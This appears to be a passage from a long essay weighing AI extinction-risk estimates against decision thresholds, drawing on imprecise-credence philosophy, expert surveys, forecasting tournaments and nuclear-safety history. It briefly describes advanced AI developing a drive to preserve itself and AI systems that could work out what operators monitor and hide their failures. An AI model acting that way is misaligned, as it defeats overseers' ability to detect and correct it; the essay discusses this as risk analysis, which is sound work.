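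Mogensen's main example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents choose to have fewer children. A larger population may strain natural resources or produce more inventions. Mogensen compares this charity with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life with bednets at under $4,500. Bednets are clearly better on direct effects alone. But if tiny changes in the risk of extinction outweigh everything else, as Bostrom's figures imply, the donor also needs to know whether bednets raise or lower that risk, and nobody does. Mogensen concludes that under maximality, a donor who cares only about the total good is permitted to give to either charity.

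Mogensen's conclusion requires a set of probabilities wide enough to include some on which the wishes do more good. He admits he can't prove the set should be that wide, and appeals to intuition. The problem is at least as serious for longtermist giving, which is justified mainly by effects on the distant future. He finds no compelling decision theory that takes the long-term future and the depth of our uncertainty seriously and still supports the priorities effective altruists usually defend.

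Anthony DiGiovanni applies the argument to existential risk in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). A pause in AI development might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early to be useful, or hold back only the developers who care about safety. Someone who has studied these possibilities may still find it arbitrary to say that a pause is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. If a public letter supporting a pause then grew from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures, that would be a little more evidence for a pause, but not enough to settle the question. DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and isn't confident that the effect of a pause is this unclear.

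DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, turns this into a general argument:

1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of the total good, people need grounds for expecting its total consequences to be better.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such grounds.
3. They do understand them too coarsely, for every pair of actions, partly because many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone.

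It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action over another for the sake of the total good. People can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion. The argument is also much weaker for narrower goals. A government that wants to protect people alive today from a pandemic doesn't need to know how its vaccines will affect the next million years.

### Acting on a best guess

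One objection to keeping a range is that people have to act, and their choice shows what their best guess was. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose isn't a reason to think one option will do more good, and that people can choose between the remaining options on other moral grounds. This is a fair answer for someone who has such grounds, but a funder whose only aim is to reduce the risk would be left with a guess or a coin toss.

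She could also give each probability in her set a weight and use the average. DiGiovanni thinks the weights would be as arbitrary as an exact credence, and the running example supports this. If she gives equal weight to every percentage point between 5% and 50%, the average is 27.5%, and she should pay 20 units for the programme. If she gives equal weight to every doubling of the risk, so that going from 5% to 10% counts as much as going from 20% to 40%, the average is 19.5%, and she shouldn't pay. Both ways of weighting the range equally are natural. But the choice between them matters little here, because paying gains her 7.5 units at 27.5% and loses her half a unit at 19.5%.

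Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, accepts that the unknown consequences of an action are unlikely to cancel out. But Lewis has also argued that people's exact forecasts of difficult political events are better than chance, and that their guesses about which actions do more good should therefore be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked such guesses about the far future, and that systematic biases could make them misleading.

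Others object that people overlook possible consequences in everyday life too, so the argument would imply that they are clueless even about crossing the road, which nobody believes. DiGiovanni answers that every plausible way of filling in the missing details supports the same choice about traffic, whereas for the far future the choice depends on how they are filled in. This is the same test as asking whether the threshold lies inside the range. Some people reject imprecise credences altogether. For example, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026) endorses Elga's conclusion.

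The essay competition that Thornley won was for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 entries in August 2026, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had all already written in favour of taking imprecision seriously, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### Robust decision making

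Policy analysts often have to plan decades ahead without agreed probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for this purpose. Analysts begin with candidate strategies and a wide range of assumptions about the future. They use a computer to work out how each strategy would do under thousands of combinations of those assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a promising strategy fails, revise it to cope with them, and run the models again.

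In the running example, suppose a strategy fails if it leaves the funder more than 10 units worse off than the best option would have. When the programme costs 20 units, paying for it at once fails if the risk is below 10%, and doing nothing fails if the risk is above 30%. So she revises the plan. She pays 4 units now, and the other 16 only if early warning signs show that the risk is above 20%. Suppose the signs are reliable but the delay loses a fifth of the benefit:

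| Strategy | Net gain if p = 5% | Net gain if p = 50% | Within 10 units of the best if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 30% or lower |
| Pay at once | −15 | +30 | 10% or higher |
| Pay in stages | −4 | +20 | anywhere from 5% to 50% |

The staged plan does acceptably across the whole set. Someone who thought 5% and 50% equally likely would also choose it, because it gains 8 units on average, compared with 7.5 for paying at once. Much of the method's benefit comes from finding a better plan, which people who use exact credences can also do. But if the risk were 50% and the warning signs failed to appear, the funder would lose 4 units and miss a gain of 30.

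Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad defend robust satisficing, the rule often used with this method. Under this rule, people choose an option that is good enough in as wide a range of circumstances as possible, instead of the option with the highest expected value. One of their arguments comes from voting theory. If each scenario is treated as a voter, choosing the option that is acceptable in the most scenarios resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

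The comparison also shows a weakness in the rule. The list of voters in an election is fixed, but analysts choose which scenarios to run, so a scenario gets ten votes if they include ten slightly different versions of it.

### Do the probabilities come back?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is attractive only because people tacitly assume that the scenarios are about equally likely. The running example suggests that this is sometimes the reason. Suppose the funder will accept a shortfall of at most 5 units. Paying at once is then good enough from 15% to 50%, while doing nothing and paying in stages are each good enough from 5% to 25%. Paying at once covers more of the range if she counts percentage points (35 against 20), but less if she counts doublings, because 50% is about three times 15% and 25% is five times 5%. To say which strategy is more robust, she has to decide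 how much each part of the range should count, which amounts to giving it a probability.

She doesn't have to weigh the parts of her set when a strategy is good enough across all of it, as the staged plan is with a tolerance of 10 units. But she still has to decide where the set ends, because if it included 60%, the staged plan would fall 12 units short there and exceed the tolerance. Maximality is just as sensitive to the set's boundaries. At a price of 20, it requires her to pay if her set runs from 21% to 50%, but leaves her undecided if the set also includes 19%. Magnus Vinding, a runner-up in the essay competition, criticised maximality for letting a single outlying probability leave a choice undecided, and proposed comparing the midpoints of the possible results to give a graded preference. In this example, the midpoint rule recommends paying, as a credence of 27.5% would, so it amounts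 to using a best guess. Clifton's reservation about graded rules was that the boundaries of anyone's set are "hopelessly fuzzy".

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, lets the boundaries depend on what is at stake. A person can be fairly confident that the right probability lies in a narrow range, and more confident that it lies in a wider one. Hill proposes that higher stakes should require more confidence, and so a wider range. (An earlier rule, by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, used only those probabilities that a person considers reliable enough.)

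Suppose the funder is fairly confident that the risk is between 15% and 25%, and very confident that it is between 5% and 50%. A pilot project costs 0.14 units and removes a thousandth of the risk, while the full version costs 14 units and removes a tenth. Both have a threshold of 14%, so someone maximising expected value with a single credence would treat them alike. Under Hill's rule, the funder can pay for the pilot based on the narrow range, which is entirely above 14%. For the full version she has to use the wide range, which includes probabilities both above and below 14%.

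Requiring more confidence can lead the funder to act or to wait, depending on the rule she combines it with. If she combines Hill's rule with the worst-case rule, the wide range makes her act as though the risk were 50%, and she pays for the full version. If she instead puts off decisions until she is confident enough, the danger continues while she waits.

Under Hill's rule, the funder has to rank ranges by how confident she is in them, but she doesn't have to say how likely each value is. A government could settle openly in advance how much confidence a given stake requires, since that is a question about caution. The funder still has to decide how far the wide range extends. If it started at 15% instead of 5%, all of it would be above the threshold, and the full version would be worth buying at every probability she took seriously.

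## Whether published estimates fall on both sides of the points where decisions change

One way to set the ends of a range of probabilities is to look at the estimates that informed people have published. For AI, there are now several large sets of estimates and a few published thresholds to compare them with.

### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in a survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). To see how much wording matters, they gave random groups of respondents different versions of a question about the worst outcomes:

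| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The outcome in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A newspaper would probably report the median of 5%, but a funder who trusted every respondent equally would act on the mean of 16%.

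Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome in the first row, so it can't be more probable than that outcome. Yet people gave it higher probabilities, and with groups of 661 and 1,321, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The jump in the median exaggerates the effect, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median moves from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more.

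A different question format had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% between five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, little more than half the mean for the outcome in the table, even though the category is at least as broad and assuming such capable machines should make it more likely.

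Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the first question. The audience had chosen to come, the question had the word "unimpeded" added, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The result doesn't show how much each difference affected the answers.

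### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to make people with different estimates learn from each other. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
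| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts were a small group, so even their median is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute adds in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that this was true even of the most active participants. Some participants blame the format, in which people left written comments and often waited a long time for a reply. Recruitment and dropout may also explain part of the gap, since 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about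 half of the experts dropped out.

The participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same things to happen in the next few years, a funder who waits to see which group is right will get little evidence from those years.

Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so each expert's estimate for extinction should be no higher than their estimate here. The median expert also attributed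 about two thirds of the total risk of such catastrophes to AI in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. A funder dividing money between AI and other dangers would therefore learn a lot from seeing which scenario occurs, even if the tournament's participants still disagreed.

Estimates for milder events are much higher, but they can't be compared with a threshold for extinction. The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes under business as usual.

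### Two pictures of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own and people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

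The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that teaching these ideas should come first. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so we can't tell from the survey whether reading about it would worry anyone else. Also, only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

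The two pictures affect the expected benefit of a pause as well as the probability. Someone who thinks an off switch will work expects a pause to remove little risk, so she has less reason to support one.

### Agreement among language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the survey's first wording to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

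The models' answers are not independent, so their close agreement gives a funder less reason to narrow her range than the same agreement among 241 people who had worked on the question separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that such systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They might understand AI better, or they might just have been trained differently, and Kauk's data can't show which.

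### Small probabilities

Rewording the question lowered the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The new wording gave examples of rare events and asked for odds, and nobody knows which change had the larger effect. In the discussion below the announcement, a Forecasting Research Institute employee suggests that the rewording would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replies that "less" could still be a lot. If asking for odds had lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would be about 1 in 33,000 instead of 3%.

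People usually see percentages used for events with a fair chance of happening, such as a candidate winning an election, and odds used for very rare events, such as winning a lottery. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore answer "1%" when a survey asks for a percentage and "1 in a million" when it asks for odds. An answer of 1% is weak evidence that the respondent would reject 0.1%, so surveys are least useful for decisions whose thresholds are well below 1%.

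### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks whether people should build advanced AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. The answer depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit.

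Take γ = 2, and set consumption today, c, to 1. The utility of a year of life is then

u = 7 − 1/c

This is 6 today, because Jones values a year of life at about six times what an average American consumes in a year. It could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. He discounts later years at 2%, half of it for time and half for the yearly risk of death. Adding up all future years gives

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

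with AI, if all goes well: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The total value is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so building AI is worth a one-off extinction risk δ if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which requires δ to be below 4.9%. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, the total with AI rises to 458, and the cut-off becomes 29%. The increase is large because a longer life adds years worth 6 or 7 each, while growth can only raise a year's value from 6 towards 7.

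These are Jones's cut-offs for different values of γ:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In later slides, Jones summarizes the extinction risk worth accepting as 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves mortality. The 2% fits γ = 3 better than γ = 2. The 33% comes from a simpler model in which AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, it is best to use AI for 40 years, by which time the total risk reaches 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup> = 33%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start. A funder who can't distinguish 1% from 2% would therefore learn very little from this version of the model.

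The researchers' median of 5% is almost exactly at the cut-off for γ = 2 with growth alone. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every cut-off in the table, so someone who accepts it should favour building AI under any of these assumptions. Someone who accepts 10% should favour building AI under the assumptions in the top row or if AI halves mortality, and otherwise oppose it.

Caring more about the future can move the cut-off in either direction. With γ = 3, infinite consumption and much less discounting, the cut-off falls to 0.9% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Jones acknowledges that, in his model, a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the chance of everyone dying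 worse, and would want lower cut-offs.

### Launch now or never

Before turning to how long to wait, Bostrom considers a simpler choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, and people can again expect 40 more years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, launching gives them more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

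The chance of success, 1 − x, must then be more than 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so x must be below about 97%. If a successful launch would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the chance of success must be more than 40/60, so x must be below 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life now, the limit on x rises to 67%.

Nearly every published estimate is below 97%. Among the researchers that *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists, only Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, is clearly above it. Yudkowsky's "over 95%" could be on either side. But the inequality is not a reason against launching later, when the risk might be lower. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited length, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

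### Four actions

To compare actions of different sizes, suppose that testing a system delays its launch by three months and removes a tenth of the risk, and that a five-year pause removes half. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 0.6% of people would die during the three months. For someone who counts only the remaining years of people now alive, the tests are worth the delay if x is above about 6%. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, again assuming that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until superintelligence ends them, the delay adds a risk of 0.025%, so the threshold is 0.25%. The last column of this table compares the thresholds with the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI researchers' medians of 5% and 10%.

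| Action | Threshold if only living people's years count | Threshold if only humanity's survival counts | Are the medians on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research: $100 million to remove a thousandth of the risk | 0.015% a decade | Close to zero | No, all are above |
| Require tests | 6% | 0.25% | Yes for living people's years; all are above for survival |
| Pause for five years | 20% | 1% | All are below for living people's years; yes for survival |
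| Prohibit for ever | 97% | Nearly 100% | No, all are below |

The research threshold comes from Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly until 2100, is about 0.05% a decade, which is still above that threshold. If the grant removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be 0.15% a decade, and the superforecasters' estimate would be too low to justify the grant.

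The thresholds for prohibition are the least secure. A permanent ban does badly in the third column because the other dangers would eventually destroy humanity. If superintelligence wouldn't reduce those dangers, a ban wouldn't reduce the chance of survival, and any risk at all would justify it. Jones's main cut-offs for 10% growth, which weigh consumption as well as survival, range from 1.9% to 57%, and the medians fall on both sides of the lower ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% and Dario Amodei's of 10–25%, among others, in support of halting the race. Those figures are well above Jones's cut-offs for growth alone when γ is 2 or 3, but below his cut-offs when AI also halves mortality, and far below Bostrom's 97%. Amodei's estimate also covers things going badly wrong "on the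 scale of human civilization", which is broader than extinction.

The published medians also don't quite fit the table, because most surveys ask for an overall risk, while the thresholds apply to the risk if someone launches superintelligence now. A person who gives 5% overall because she thinks there is only a 50% chance of a launch puts the risk at 10% if a launch happens, and should support the tests on either set of values.

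The 2023 survey suggests that researchers set different thresholds for different actions. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, but 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38% preferred faster. Since 47% of those who answered the first wording put the risk at 10% or more, quite a few researchers must think a risk that high justifies more research but not a slowdown.

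The median estimates range from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the researchers' 10%, a factor of 26, and the thresholds vary about as much. Changing only what counts as a loss moves the threshold for tests by a factor of 23 and the threshold for a pause by a factor of about 20, while Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth differ by a factor of 30. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% and cares about humanity's survival should therefore support the tests, while a researcher who puts it at 5% and counts only the years of people now alive should oppose them.

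## What the record shows about precise forecasts and explicit risk models

A superforecaster who puts the risk from AI at 0.38% and a researcher who puts it at 5% may disagree about a pause, but their figures are useful only if people can tell such risks apart. Researchers can test this ability on forecasts of elections, exam scores and share prices, though not on forecasts of extinction. A few explicit models of rare disasters can also be checked against actual events.

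### Rounding off 888,328 forecasts

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tells this story, then measures how much accuracy forecasters lose when they express probabilities less precisely than they could.

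The data come from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The data cover 888,328 numerical forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

Friedman and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the 0–100% scale into a few bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and scored it again. With two bins, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%, which is roughly what analysts do when they write only "we judge that" something is true. Three bins correspond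 to low, medium and high confidence. The official phrases of US intelligence, from "remote" to "almost certain", make seven bins of unequal width.

This is how much worse the average score became:

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 31% | 15% | 49% | 562% |
| Three bins | 12% | 6% | 18% | 236% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40% |
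| Seven official phrases | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6% |

The 562% figure is so large partly because superforecasters had so little error before rounding. Someone who says 99% and is right 99% of the time has an average score of 0.0099. Rounding those forecasts to 75% raises the score to 0.0675, which is 582% worse. For someone who says 90% and is right 90% of the time, the same rounding makes the score only 25% worse. The median loss for superforecasters with two bins was 142%.

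For each question, Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which the typical loss was no longer statistically detectable. The average was about six, though 42% of the questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster could make use of about 11 bins.

These results partly support the view that a rough probability is usually enough. The average forecaster lost almost no accuracy when limited to seven phrases with agreed meanings, and Kennedy could have learned what he needed to know from even a rough "30%". But two or three levels are too few, and any coarse scale loses the most information when the forecasters are good.

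The official phrases did much better than seven equal bins for superforecasters because the phrases' bins at both ends are narrow. "Remote" covers only forecasts up to 5%, while the lowest equal bin goes up to 14%. Precision therefore matters most near 0% and 100%, where most estimates of extinction risk lie. Ordinary forecasters were not good at making precise forecasts in that range. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does, rounding their forecasts below 14% to the middle of that bin improved their typical score by 7.5%. The same rounding made superforecasters' typical score 55% worse.

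Even the official phrases are too coarse for some decisions about extinction. The tournament estimates of 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts would both count as "remote". If the true risk is 0.38%, replacing it with 3% adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score but makes the danger look eight times as large. A funder whose threshold is 1% would fund a programme she should turn down.

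Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found that the benefit of precision didn't come only from easy questions that were about to close. It also appeared at longer range, but that range was still only months, and the year 2100 is more than 300 times as far away as the 76-day average. The skill also seems to depend on practice, which forecasters can't get with extinctions. People who had received an hour of training or had answered more questions could make finer distinctions, whereas education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once overall accuracy was taken into account. Some of the effect of answering more questions is statistical, since small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample.

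### How the tournament's forecasters have done

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The largest surprises in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* are about AI. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave in 2022 to what actually happened:

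| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In each row, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. The four rows are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all of them. The combined ratio is therefore probably much closer to that of a single row than to the product of all four, which is about 65.

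The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

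Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The first rule's success shouldn't reassure anyone about extinction, because a forecaster who predicts every year that humanity will survive will have a perfect record for as long as anyone is alive to check it.

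Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

In the tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so a funder can't use accuracy so far to settle the argument about extinction. With only 38 questions, that doesn't prove there is no connection. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will be further evidence about who understood the pace of AI, but someone can be right about the pace and wrong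 about whether people will keep control.

### When equal shares beat the optimiser

Finance is a harder test of explicit models, because investors have plenty of data and find out quickly whether a model has worked. In the standard theory, an investor estimates each asset's average return, how much its returns vary, and how closely they move with those of every other asset. For 25 assets, this means 350 estimates. A computer then uses them to find the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk.

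*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, 2009) compared 14 versions of this method with putting an equal share of the money into each asset. Using seven sets of market data, it fitted each version only to past returns, then tested it on later ones. None of the 14 consistently did better than equal shares.

The optimiser fails because it favours assets that estimation errors make look better than they are. If an asset has had a lucky ten years, its estimated return is too high, so the optimiser gives it a large share of the portfolio. This is the optimizer's curse, repeated for every asset in the portfolio. In one dataset of US stock market sectors, the optimised portfolio would have had a ratio of return to risk of 0.38 if the investor had known the average returns and correlations in advance. With estimates from past data, its ratio was 0.08,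 compared with 0.19 for a portfolio split equally among the assets.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The market would also have to behave in the same way for all that time. Analysts commonly use five or ten years of data.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was estimating returns from short recent periods. When they used longer records or simple, sensible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. So the comparison is mainly evidence against putting noisy estimates into a model that treats them as exact.

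Equal shares also do well in these tests because the assets are fairly similar, so the best portfolio is close to an equal one. Existential risks may differ by much more. The funder in the earlier example had 10 units to split between AI, with a true risk of 20%, and pandemics, with a true risk of 5%. If she gives 5 units to each, she loses 14% of the possible gain. If she optimises with a mistaken estimate of 10% for AI, she loses 2%, and with a mistaken estimate of 2%, she loses 41%. As long as she is right about pandemics, optimising does better than equal shares whenever her estimate for AI is above 5%, because she then knows which risk is greater. Equal shares are useful protection for someone who might have the order wrong.

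She also has to decide which risks get their own share. Splitting the money equally among AI, natural pandemics and engineered pandemics gives pandemics two thirds of it, while counting all pandemics as one risk gives them half. Investors have the same problem, but the assets they can buy already have names and prices.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a reactor disaster of a kind that had not yet happened at any large commercial plant. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had examined two American plants. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then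 works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Rasmussen's team could estimate many of the probabilities at the bottom of the fault trees from the records of real pumps and valves.

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, because a reactor that could survive that was supposed to survive anything less. Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks, ordinary interruptions such as a loss of power, and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk. These were much more common than a large break, and several minor failures could combine to melt the core.

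The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most meltdowns would harm few people outside the plant, so the study's summary made the danger to the public look tiny. It compared the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill a thousand people with the chance that a meteor would.

Critics attacked these totals, and the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 Lewis's group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also complained that the Commission still paid too little attention to small leaks, interruptions and human error in its research and rules. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the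 overall risk figure reliable.

Two months later, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck, and cooling water escaped through it. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators, misled by their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water and turned the cooling down. About half the core melted as a result, though very little radiation reached the public. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of sequence, in which an interruption leads to a small leak and human error turns the leak into a disaster. The same type of valve had stuck open in 1977 at an Ohio plant, where the operators made the same mistake but noticed in time.

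The accident was also evidence about the total risk of a core melting. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melted core in that time was about 2.5%, compared with 22% at 1 in 2,000, so the accident was about nine times as likely on the higher figure. Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima have since lost their cores too, which makes five in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 4,000. This is only a crude check, because most of those reactors differed from the two in the study and one tsunami caused three of the five losses. It suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, perhaps by a factor of five.

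The study's ranking of problems was therefore more reliable than its total estimate of 1 in 20,000. In 1975, someone could have used the ranking to choose between stronger large pipes and better operator training without believing that estimate. Using the study to decide whether to allow reactors near cities would have required believing it.

The ranking still depended on knowing how a reactor works. Jackson and colleagues point out that such analysis assumes people can identify most ways of failing in advance. AI systems fit this assumption poorly because their reasoning is hard to inspect, they work in open-ended settings, and they can fail in ways that hide the failure. A reactor valve may also stick open while an instrument suggests that it is closed, but an AI system might be able to work out what its operators are monitoring.

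### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

For asteroids, the models are good enough that almost nobody argues about the probabilities. A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and its orbit might bring it into the Earth on 22 December 2032. Here is how NASA's estimate changed as astronomers measured its position again and again:

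| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% | The International Asteroid Warning Network prepared a formal warning, and issued it two days later |
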